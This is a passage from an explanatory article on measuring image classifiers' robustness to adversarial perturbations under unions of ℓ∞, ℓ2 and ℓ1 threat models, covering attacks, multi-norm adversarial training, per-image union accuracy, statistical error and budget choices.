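# Evaluating Robustness Against Unions of Threat Models

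## What is a union of threat models?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that the classifier returns the wrong label. To measure how well a classifier withstands such changes, researchers first choose a threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker may make to an image. A union of threat models combines several of these sets. The attacker may use a change from any of them and may pick a different one for each image, so the classifier is robust on an image only if no change in any of the sets fools it.

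The practice exists because a classifier that resists one kind of change often has almost no resistance to another.

### Images, loss and gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Researchers scale these numbers to between 0 and 1. The length of the list, called the input dimension, differs greatly between the three image datasets used in most work on unions.

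| Dataset | Content | Image size | Classes | Input dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 28×28 | 10 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour pictures | 32×32 | 10 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs | usually 224×224 | 1,000 | 150,528 |

MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*); the grid size comes from Idiap's *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). For ImageNet, researchers mostly use a 1,000-class subset with 1,281,167 training and 50,000 validation images (*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, 2026). The 224×224 format is a convention and some models take larger images, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) had to deal with when they built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust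 classifiers.

The loss L(θ, x, y) scores a classifier's answer. It is high when the model with weights θ gives a low probability to the true label y of image x, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image makes this easy because it gives a slope for each number in the image. Each slope shows which direction to move that number and how much the loss will respond.

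Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that hardly perceptible changes of this kind make networks misclassify images, and that the same change often fools a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to one line with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every number in the image by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope. On an ImageNet photograph, ε = 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) sets out a variant of this method for an attacker who wants a particular wrong label, which shifts every pixel in the direction that lowers the loss for that label.

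Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such tiny shifts matter. If the model multiplies n inputs by weights of average magnitude m, then moving each input by ε in the worst direction changes the output by εmn. This change grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. With 150,528 inputs, many imperceptible shifts add up to a large change in the output.

### Threat models and the three norms

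In security work, a threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities (Carlini et al., 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). Work on unions usually fixes the goals and knowledge (the attacker wants any wrong label and knows everything about the model) and varies only the capabilities, so "threat model" comes to mean the set of allowed changes to the input.

To define that set, one needs a way to measure the size of a change. Write δ for the list of differences between the altered image and the original. Three measures, called norms, dominate:

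- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single difference, max |δᵢ|. A limit on it permits a slight change everywhere in the image.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²). A limit on it permits a spread-out but uneven change, larger where it does more damage.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute differences, Σ|δᵢ|. A limit on it permits a large change to a few pixels.

The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms can rank the same two changes differently. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 produces a faint haze with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01, an ℓ2 norm of about 0.55 and an ℓ1 norm of about 30.7. Turning a single black pixel white changes three numbers by 1 each, which gives an ℓ∞ norm of 1, an ℓ2 norm of about 1.73 and an ℓ1 norm of 3. The white pixel is therefore 100 times as large a change as the haze in the ℓ∞ norm, but only about a tenth as large in the ℓ1 norm.

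An ℓ1 limit caps the total change to an input but not how that change is distributed. ℓ1 attacks tend to concentrate it on a few pixels, though the definition doesn't require this. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tests three such attacks with an added cap on how far any single input value can move. With caps of 32/255 or less, the attacks kept a median 97% of their success across 18 settings, while the median peak change fell by 80%. All 18 settings used models without robustness training. Models with such training responded to the cap much less uniformly.

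A threat model's budget, ε, is the largest change it allows, measured by its norm. All changes within the budget form a ball, written Bₚ(εₚ) for the norm ℓₚ. For CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. Researchers choose budgets small enough that the true label should not change, because a classifier that labels an altered image a truck is not wrong if a person would also call it a truck.

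Real attackers do not confine themselves to norm balls. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited, but defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails against these simple changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. A model that withstands the simple changes may still fail against realistic ones.

### Accuracy under attack

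Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly under every change the attacker is allowed to make. It is hard to compute because confirming that an image is safe would require ruling out a misclassification at every point in a ball with thousands of dimensions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that this computation is NP-hard for ℓp balls even when the network has a single layer.

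So researchers run attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound. If attacks break 4,000 of 10,000 test images, including those the model misclassified without an attack, the model's true robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack can only lower that figure. Certified methods give lower bounds by proving that no adversarial example exists around a given image, but these bounds are often far below the true robust accuracy unless certification was part of the model's training.

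The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the image itself or from a random point in the ball around it, then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Take a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. If the step has left the allowed set, project back to the nearest point inside it.

For ℓ∞ this gives the update

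$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

where S is the set of allowed changes, α the step size and Π the projection, which here just clips each number to within ε of its original value. The best direction depends on the norm, as Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, explain. An ℓ∞ step moves every number equally, an ℓ2 step follows the gradient itself, and an ℓ1 step in practice moves only the few numbers with the steepest slopes.

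In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for trusting PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. However, their evidence was for ℓ∞, and ℓ1 proved much harder to attack well.

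Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training its standard form. The idea is to attack the training images afresh as the model learns and to train on the attacked versions, which amounts to solving

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, which PGD approximates, and the outer minimization is ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried the idea on MNIST with their one-step attack, cutting a network's error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. With PGD, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attack they tried.

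Many rival defences have fared worse, often for the same reason, gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines a model as masking its gradients when the local gradient does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Gradient-based attacks then fail, so the model looks robust even though the adversarial examples still exist.

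In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network, including its weights. A gradient-free attack uses only the model's outputs, so misleading gradients do not affect it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of those completely and one partially. PGD-based adversarial training was one of the two that did not use gradient masking, which partly explains why nearly every method for handling several norms builds on it.

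### Why one norm is not enough

Adversarial training protects against the attacks used in training, but not necessarily against others. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, tested a very large CIFAR-10 network, WideResNet-70-16, trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. It kept 65.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 66.9% under ℓ2, but only 8.1% under ℓ1. This was one of the best models on an ℓ∞ leaderboard, and RobustBench launched with separate leaderboards for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but none for ℓ1. Across ten RobustBench models, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that worst-case accuracy over several norms is on average 23.5 percentage points lower than ℓ∞ accuracy. This gap is smaller than the WideResNet's but still large, and a single-norm test would not reveal it.

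Robustness to ℓ∞ changes and robustness to ℓ1 changes can require a model to rely on different features. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) shows this with a toy problem. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which usually matches the correct class, and d noisy weak features, each only slightly correlated with the correct class. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its answer under any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, but an attacker with an ℓ1 budget just above 1 can flip the answer by changing that feature. If a classifier instead sums the weak features, flipping its answer takes an ℓ1 change that grows with √d, but a tiny ℓ∞ shift applied to all the weak features reverses their correlation with the correct class.

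Tramèr and Boneh prove that for this problem, with suitable budgets, every classifier has an average error of at least one half across the two threat models, which is no better than always predicting the same class. The tradeoff was milder on real images, where the networks they trained on several attacks together usually had 5 to 10 points more error than models trained on each attack alone. The gap was much larger on MNIST because of gradient masking.

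Hence the union. For the three standard norms, the set of allowed changes is

$$\Delta = B_1(\varepsilon_1) \cup B_2(\varepsilon_2) \cup B_\infty(\varepsilon_\infty)$$

and union accuracy is the share of images that survive every attack in every one of the sets. The definition has bite only if no ball contains another. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein calculate that an ℓ1 budget above about 96.4 would swallow the ℓ∞ ball whole, and the problem would collapse back into a single norm. The customary ℓ1 budget, 12, is far below that, so each ball holds changes that the other excludes.

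A union can include any set of changes that preserves the true label, not only norm balls. Tramèr and Boneh also study small rotations and translations, which barely change how a picture looks but alter almost every pixel value. Researchers have also proposed threat models based on colour shifts and other distortions.

### Training against several norms

Six training methods recur in the results. All modify the inner maximum of adversarial training, the step that determines which attacked images the model learns from.

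- **MAX**, from Tramèr and Boneh, runs an attack for each norm and trains on whichever attacked image gives the highest loss.
- **AVG**, also from Tramèr and Boneh, runs the same attacks and trains on all of them.
- **MSD** (multi steepest descent), from Maini and colleagues, builds one attack that tries a step for each norm at every iteration and keeps the most damaging.
- **SAT** (stochastic adversarial training), from Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, draws one norm at random for each batch of images.
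- **E-AT** (extreme norm adversarial training), from Croce and Hein, uses only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, one per batch, and relies on geometry to cover ℓ2.
- **RAMP**, from Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, pulls the model's outputs on two differently attacked versions of an image together and mixes in useful parts of ordinary, unattacked training.

The first five methods differ as much in training time as in quality. Croce and Hein estimate that MAX and AVG take nearly three times as long as training against one norm and MSD about twice as long, while SAT and E-AT add almost no time. Jiang and Singh observe that MAX and MSD, which always train on the worst case, tend to gain union accuracy at the expense of clean accuracy, while AVG tends to do the opposite.

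MSD is still in use in 2026. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses it to train a continuous family of networks between an ℓ1-robust model and an ℓ∞-robust one, then combines specialists from that family and routes each image to one of them. On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the system beat the best earlier method in the comparison by 2.37 percentage points of union accuracy.

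## How is accuracy against a union of attacks computed?

Union accuracy is one minus an error rate, which Tramèr and Boneh define formally. They start with a single threat model S and a classifier f:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f;S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{r\in S}\; \mathbb{1}[f(x+r)\neq y]\right]$$

The term in brackets equals 1 if any change r in the set S makes f mislabel the image x, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all images, it gives the share that a perfect attacker could break. For several threat models S₁, …, Sₙ, Tramèr and Boneh define two risks:

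$$\mathcal{R}_{\max} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f;\,S_1\cup\dots\cup S_n), \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f;S_i)$$

R_max is the error rate against an attacker who picks, for each image, whichever type of change makes the model mislabel it. R_avg is the error rate against a weaker attacker, who must use a randomly drawn type but can choose the most damaging change of that type. Union accuracy is 1 − R_max and average accuracy is 1 − R_avg. Every budget allows the image to be left unchanged, so an image that the model mislabels without any attack counts as an error in both R_max and R_avg.

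Tramèr and Boneh consider R_avg, the average error across perturbation types, the clearest measure of the tradeoff between types, but they consider R_max, the error against the union, more natural for security. They prove that no classifier can have an R_avg below one half on the toy problem. Because R_max is never smaller than R_avg, the same bound holds for the union.

### The per-image procedure

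No practical attack finds the true maximum, so evaluators estimate R_max by running many attacks and keeping a record for each image:

1. Classify the unmodified test images. Give each image a flag, 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
2. Run every attack for every threat model, including every restart (a fresh run from a new random starting point).
3. For each altered image, check that the change is within the budget and that every pixel is still between 0 and 1. If it passes this check and the model mislabels it, set the flag to 0 for good.
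4. Count the flags that still equal 1 and divide by the number of images.

The check in step 3 matters because some attacks search for the smallest change that fools the model without limiting it to the budget. Tramèr and Boneh ran several such attacks and discarded any result outside the ball.

An evaluator who needs only union accuracy can skip the remaining attacks on an image once its flag reaches 0. Computing per-norm accuracy requires a separate column of flags for each norm, because an image broken by an ℓ∞ attack may still survive every ℓ1 attack. An image's union flag is then 1 only if its flag in every column is 1.

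Write cᵢ(a) = 1 if the model labels image i correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. For N images the procedure computes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a c_i(a) \quad\text{and not}\quad \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i(a)$$

The expression on the right is the accuracy under the single most damaging attack, which can be far higher than the accuracy against the union. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an extreme case with n images and n attacks, where each attack breaks exactly one image, a different one for each attack. With 100 images and 100 attacks, the model scores 99% against every attack separately, but its accuracy against the union is 0%. Goodfellow calls the per-image method attack bundling and added it to CleverHans, a software library of attacks.

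The two calculations usually give similar answers when all the attacks share a norm. Carlini and colleagues recommend per-image reporting but note that accuracy under the strongest single attack is often very close to the per-image worst case. In Goodfellow's test on an MNIST model, a bundle of a 40-step PGD attack, a 1,000-step one and random noise was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone, although adding restarts helped more.

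The gap can be larger across norms because the attacks make different kinds of changes. Maini and colleagues took the worst case over all attacks for each image. Their MAX model on CIFAR-10 had 39.4% accuracy against ℓ1, its weakest norm, and 34.9% against the union.

AutoAttack runs four attacks within one norm and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. A union test combines norms in the same way, so an image's final result doesn't depend on whether two attacks belong to the same norm. Restarts also fit this rule, since Goodfellow treats n restarts of one attack as n bundled attacks.

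In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) apply the per-image idea to distances. Each of their attacks searches for the smallest change that fools the model, and for each image they keep the shortest distance that any attack found. They call the resulting curve of accuracy against perturbation budget the attack frontier. They then build small ensembles that approximate it with a fixed number of queries (forward and backward passes through the model). Under ℓ2, an ensemble limited to 4,000 queries came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 models, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

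Scionis and colleagues evaluate each norm separately, but distances of this kind would also give union accuracy. An image counts as robust to the union if its shortest distance in each norm exceeds that norm's budget. An evaluator could therefore change the budgets and recompute the score without running new attacks.

Accuracy against a union assumes an attacker who can try every attack on an image and use the one that works. Goodfellow points out that some real attackers can't, for example because they don't see the image in advance and have little time. An attacker with a copy of the model can test every attack on the copy and send only the successful image to the real system. An image that fools a model with randomized outputs once may not do so again, so Goodfellow suggests choosing the image that does best on average over several calls.

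### A worked example

Suppose a test set has ten images. A model correctly classifies images 1 to 5 under all ℓ∞ attacks, images 1 to 7 under all ℓ2 attacks, and images 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 under all ℓ1 attacks.

| Images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 4, 5 | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 6, 7 | wrong | correct | correct | wrong |
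| 8, 9, 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Accuracy** | **50%** | **70%** | **50%** | **30%** |

The average accuracy is (50 + 70 + 50)/3 = 56.7%, and the lowest per-norm accuracy is 50%. The union accuracy is 30%, because only images 1, 2 and 3 are classified correctly under every attack.

Union accuracy can change even if the number of images that survive ℓ1 stays the same. If images 1 to 5 survive ℓ1, union accuracy rises to 50%. If images 6 to 10 survive it, no image survives both ℓ∞ and ℓ1, so union accuracy is 0%. The three per-norm accuracies and their average are the same in all these cases, so they are not enough to compute union accuracy.

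They do set limits on it. If A₁, …, Aₙ are the per-norm accuracies as fractions, then

$$\max\left(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i-(n-1)\right)\;\le\; \text{union accuracy}\;\le\;\min_i A_i$$

The upper limit holds because an image counted as correct under the union must also be classified correctly under the norm with the lowest accuracy. Every image misclassified under the union is misclassified under at least one norm, so the union's error rate is at most the sum of the per-norm error rates. This gives 1 − U ≤ Σ(1 − Aᵢ), where U is the union accuracy and Aᵢ is the accuracy under norm i. Rearranging gives the lower limit.

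In the example, the lower limit is max(0, 1.7 − 2) = 0. With three norms, it rises above zero only when average accuracy exceeds two thirds, and the models in the next table are all well below that. In practice, then, the lower limit is uninformative, and an evaluator has to measure accuracy against the union directly.

### Average and union on real models

Croce and Hein trained a small network, PreAct ResNet-18, from scratch on CIFAR-10 with eight methods. Three attack the training images under one norm, and the other five are multi-norm methods from the previous section. The budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. All figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

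| Training | Union | Average | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 6.3 | 38.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 84.0 |
| ℓ2 only | 20.9 | 40.5 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 88.9 |
| ℓ1 only | 22.1 | 48.8 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 85.9 |
| SAT | 40.4 | 54.2 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 83.9 |
| AVG | 40.1 | 53.8 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 84.6 |
| MAX | 44.0 | 53.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 80.4 |
| MSD | 43.9 | 53.4 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 81.1 |
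| E-AT | 42.4 | 54.2 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 81.9 |

SAT has higher average accuracy than MAX (54.2% vs. 53.4%) but lower union accuracy (40.4% vs. 44.0%). Its accuracy is 5.4 points higher under ℓ1 attacks and 2.0 points higher under ℓ2 attacks, but 5.0 points lower under ℓ∞ attacks. The gains outweigh the loss in the average, but they add almost nothing to union accuracy because most of the extra images that SAT classifies correctly under ℓ1 attacks are misclassified under ℓ∞ attacks.

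Union accuracy also separates the methods more clearly than average accuracy does. Average accuracy varies by 0.8 points across the five multi-norm methods, about the same as the standard deviation between SAT's training runs. Union accuracy varies by 3.9 points, and the standard deviation for both SAT and MAX is 0.7. With a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, SAT again leads MAX on average accuracy (56.2% to 54.6%) and trails it on union accuracy (45.7% to 47.4%).

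Both scores are valid, but they describe different attackers. The union is the appropriate one if the attacker is expected to choose the method, and the table shows how misleading the average can be in that case. The ℓ1-only model has an average accuracy of 48.8%, just 5.4 points below SAT, but its union accuracy is little more than half of SAT's. The main objection to the union is that one very hard attack can determine it almost alone, which is why the MultiRobustBench leaderboard uses a different score.

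Reporting the lowest per-norm accuracy, instead of checking each image against every attack, would overstate union accuracy. The error would be small for SAT, whose ℓ∞ accuracy is 40.7% and union accuracy 40.4%, but it would be 1.7 points for MAX and 4.4 points for the ℓ2-only model.

The gap between union accuracy and the lowest single-norm accuracy tends to grow as the two lowest single-norm accuracies get closer together. SAT is much less accurate under ℓ∞ than under ℓ1, and nearly every image that survives the ℓ∞ attacks also survives the others. The ℓ2-only model is about equally weak under ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and each norm breaks some images that the other doesn't. The gap is larger still in Croce and Hein's MNIST results, where SAT scored 62.0% under ℓ∞, 65.7% under ℓ2 and 61.3% under ℓ1, but 53.9% on the union, 7.4 points below its ℓ1 accuracy.

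### Do the same images survive every attack?

Tramèr and Boneh noticed that R_max and R_avg were very close for their best models, and concluded that most images resist either all types of attack or none. With two types of attack, the share of images that survive exactly one is twice the gap between average and union accuracy. An image that survives both adds equally to the average and the union, while an image that survives only one adds half as much to the average and nothing to the union.

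Their CIFAR-10 model trained with MAX on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks had a union accuracy of 61.1% and an average accuracy of 64.1%. Doubling the 3.0-point gap gives the share of images that survived only one attack type, 6.0%. Another 61.1% survived both and 32.9% survived neither, so 94% of images fit the all-or-none description.

Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are inherently easier to classify robustly, whatever the type of change. These might be typical, uncluttered pictures of their class.

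The pattern depends on the model, though. The CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ∞ attacks alone had a union accuracy of 16.4% and an average accuracy of 44.9% across attack types, so it classified 57% of images correctly under exactly one type. The test images were the same for each model, so differences in image difficulty alone can't explain the result.

The pattern also weakens with three norms. In Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 table, SAT has 68.0% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 40.4% on the union, so at least 27.6% of the images withstand ℓ2 attacks but fail against an ℓ∞ or ℓ1 attack. For MAX the figure is at least 22.0%. Croce and Hein use a larger ℓ∞ budget than Tramèr and Boneh (8/255 instead of 4/255) and a larger ℓ1 budget. Their ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is comparatively easy to withstand, so an image can resist ℓ2 attacks and fail against the other types, rather than being robust to all three or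 fragile to all three.

The best union accuracy a single model could reach also depends on how much its failures under different attacks overlap. Tramèr and Boneh compare their models with specialists, each trained against one type of attack. On CIFAR-10, the specialists reached 71.0% under ℓ∞ and 66.2% under ℓ1. If a single model matched both, and every image that survived ℓ1 also survived ℓ∞, its union accuracy would be 66.2% and its average accuracy 68.6%. Their model fell short of these figures by 5.1 and 4.5 points, respectively.

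### Sampling error

Attacks on large networks are slow, and a union test multiplies the cost by the number of norms, so researchers often test on a sample of images. Tramèr and Boneh used 1,000 test images and Maini and colleagues the first 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000. Since each image's union flag is 0 or 1, the standard error of a measured accuracy p on N images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For an accuracy of 50% measured on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval is about ±3.1 points. With all 10,000 images, the interval shrinks to about ±1.0 points.

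This interval accounts only for the choice of test images, not for the randomness of training or for weak attacks, which always raise the measured accuracy. Averaging over several training runs reduces the error from training randomness, but it barely reduces the sampling error if every run uses the same 1,000 test images.

The difference between two models' scores is noisier than either score alone if the scores are treated as independent. Tramèr and Boneh's MAX and AVG models, trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, had union accuracies of 61.1% and 59.4%. Under that assumption, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±4.3 points, so the MAX model's 1.7-point lead could easily be chance.

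Paired comparisons are tighter because both models face the same images. An image that both models get right, or both get wrong, has no effect on the difference. If b images survive only under model A and c only under model B, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/N and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}\,}$$

Suppose that on 1,000 images model A scores 52% and model B 48%, and that only A survives on 70 of the images and only B on 30. If we treat the two scores as independent, their difference is 4 ± 4.4 points, which is consistent with no difference. The paired calculation gives 4 ± 1.9 points, which clearly favors A.

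Pairing helps more when the models disagree on fewer images. Two models trained in similar ways usually fail on many of the same images, so the gain is large. The calculation needs the flags for each image, not only the two percentages. Publishing the flags along with the score lets others make the tighter comparison later.

### When "union" means something else

Not every score labelled "union" comes from the per-image procedure. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains separate copies of a network on goals such as ℓ∞ and ℓ2 robustness, and periodically merges their weights. Its "Union" column is the average of the model's AutoAttack accuracies under ℓ∞ and ℓ2. This is 1 − R_avg for those two threat models, and it leaves out ℓ1.

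In the paper's table, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training has 44.37% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 56.99% under ℓ2 attacks, with a "Union" accuracy of 50.68%. A per-image union can't exceed the lower of the two accuracies, 44.37%.

The definition can change which method appears to win. On the same network, the version of Generalist that combines ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training has the highest "Union", 55.67%, which is the average of 46.24% under ℓ∞ and 65.09% under ℓ2. The method labeled RMC in the table scores 51.95%, the average of 48.32% and 55.57%. Generalist's per-image union is at most 46.24%, while RMC's could be as high as 48.32%. It is unknown which has the higher per-image union, because the averages don't show which images survived. If the weaker norm largely determines the union, as it did for Croce and Hein's multi-norm models, RMC would be ahead.

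The result for Generalist is firmer on the larger network, WRN-32-10, where its ℓ∞ accuracy of 53.29% is also the best in the table. Its lead may well survive a proper union test, but the size of that lead is less certain. On CIFAR-100 with this network, Wang and colleagues report a "Union" more than 4 points above the best rival, 33.38% against 29.21%. The gap between those two models is only 1.64 points in ℓ∞, the weaker norm, so most of the advantage comes from ℓ2.

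Comparisons between papers are affected more. Wang and colleagues list E-AT on a ResNet-18 with a "Union" of 45.34%, and Croce and Hein list it with a union accuracy of 42.4%. Despite the higher figure, E-AT's per-image union accuracy must have been at least 7 points lower in Wang and colleagues' later test, because it can't exceed the ℓ∞ accuracy. That was 34.98% in their test and 43.0% in Croce and Hein's.

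A reader can catch the most obvious mislabeled union scores from the printed table. *S²O* (2026) notes that union accuracy by definition cannot exceed the lowest per-norm accuracy, so a "union" score above that limit must be something else, most likely an average. If the table omits some of the norms, a score below the limit could be either a union accuracy or an average, so the reader also needs the list of threat models and the rule for combining them.

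## How large a change is each attack allowed to make?

A union accuracy applies only to the set of budgets used to measure it, and researchers have chosen different sets. All budgets below are on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

| Source | Dataset | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 2 | 10 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | none | 2000/255 |
| Maini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 12 |
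| Madaan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 128/255 | 2000/255 |
| Croce and Hein | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Croce and Hein | ImageNet | 4/255 | 2 | 255 |

Tramèr and Boneh have no ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 because they studied rotations and translations there instead. Their ℓ1 budget of 2000/255, or 7.84, is about a third smaller than the 12 that later work adopted. The ImageNet ℓ1 budget is 255 on the 0-to-1 scale, not 255/255. That is enough to turn 85 black pixels white in an image of 50,176 pixels. The CIFAR-10 budget of 12 is enough for 4 pixels out of 1,024.

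Even the small difference between ℓ∞ budgets of 0.03 and 8/255 can make results hard to compare. Croce and Hein re-tested the MSD model that Maini and colleagues had released and measured a union accuracy of 41.4%, against the published 47.0%. They attribute the drop to their stronger attacks, but their ℓ∞ budget was also about 5% larger. Because the model is least robust to ℓ∞ attacks, some of the drop may come from the larger budget.

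### A result with the wrong budget

Madaan and colleagues reported 55.0% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10 at a stated budget of 2000/255. Croce and Hein (2021) tested the same model in *Mind the Box*, a paper on ℓ1 attacks. They asked Madaan and colleagues about the figure and learned that it was for a budget of 12.

The retest results are consistent with that answer. On 1,000 test images, a PGD-based ℓ1 attack by Tramèr and Boneh left the model with 55.1% accuracy at a budget of 12 and 62.7% at a budget of 8. The ℓ1 version of AutoAttack, which is stronger, left it with 51.9% and 60.6% at the same budgets.

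The wrong label made the model of Madaan and colleagues look worse than it was. Maini and colleagues had reported accuracies of 54.0% for their AVG model and 53.0% for MSD, both at a budget of 12. A reader who trusted the label would have concluded that the Madaan model only about matched those two in a much easier test. At the same budget and under the same strong attack, the Madaan model was more accurate than both by about 5 points.

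### Why no ball should contain another

Evaluating against a union of three balls tests three threat models only if no ball contains another. Whether one does depends on the budgets and the input dimension d.

The points of an ℓ∞ ball farthest from its centre are the corners, where every value changes by the full ε∞. A corner has an ℓ2 norm of √d·ε∞ and an ℓ1 norm of d·ε∞. On CIFAR-10 with ε∞ = 8/255, the ℓ1 norm is 96.4, as Croce and Hein calculated, and the ℓ2 norm is 1.74, so an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74 or more would contain the whole ℓ∞ ball.

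The ℓ1 budget has to be below 27.7, not just below 96.4, or the ℓ1 ball would contain the whole ℓ2 ball. A change with ℓ2 norm ε2 has its largest ℓ1 norm, √d·ε2, when it is spread evenly over all the values, and for ε2 = 0.5 this is 27.7.

The ℓ1 ball allows concentrated changes that the other two balls exclude. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 12 can change 12 values fully, from 0 to 1 or back. That change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of √12, or 3.46, which puts it far outside the other two balls. If the ℓ2 budget were raised to 3.5, the ℓ2 ball would contain every change the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attackers could make, and testing against the union would be the same as testing against ℓ2 attacks alone.

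The standard budgets pass these checks, but a set used in recent work does not. Jiang and Singh tested RAMP on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 with the usual 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, and *S²O* reuses these budgets. Changing every value by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.435, so this ℓ∞ ball lies entirely inside the ℓ2 ball, and the test has two threat models instead of three.

The extra ℓ∞ column doesn't distort union accuracy, but it inflates the average. E-AT's average in this test is 64.3% with the column and 59.8% without it.

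In practice the test is even narrower, because union accuracy equals ℓ1 accuracy to the tenth of a point for all six models that Jiang and Singh trained at these budgets and for the one that *S²O* adds. Almost every image that survived the ℓ1 attacks also survived the ℓ2 attacks, even though the ℓ2 ball does not lie inside the ℓ1 ball. A three-norm test needs balls that don't lie inside one another, but this doesn't guarantee that all three norms affect the score.

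### How much ℓ2 robustness comes with the other two norms

E-AT gains ℓ2 robustness without training on ℓ2 attacks. The amount depends on the attack budgets, and Croce and Hein calculate it using two results from their earlier work.

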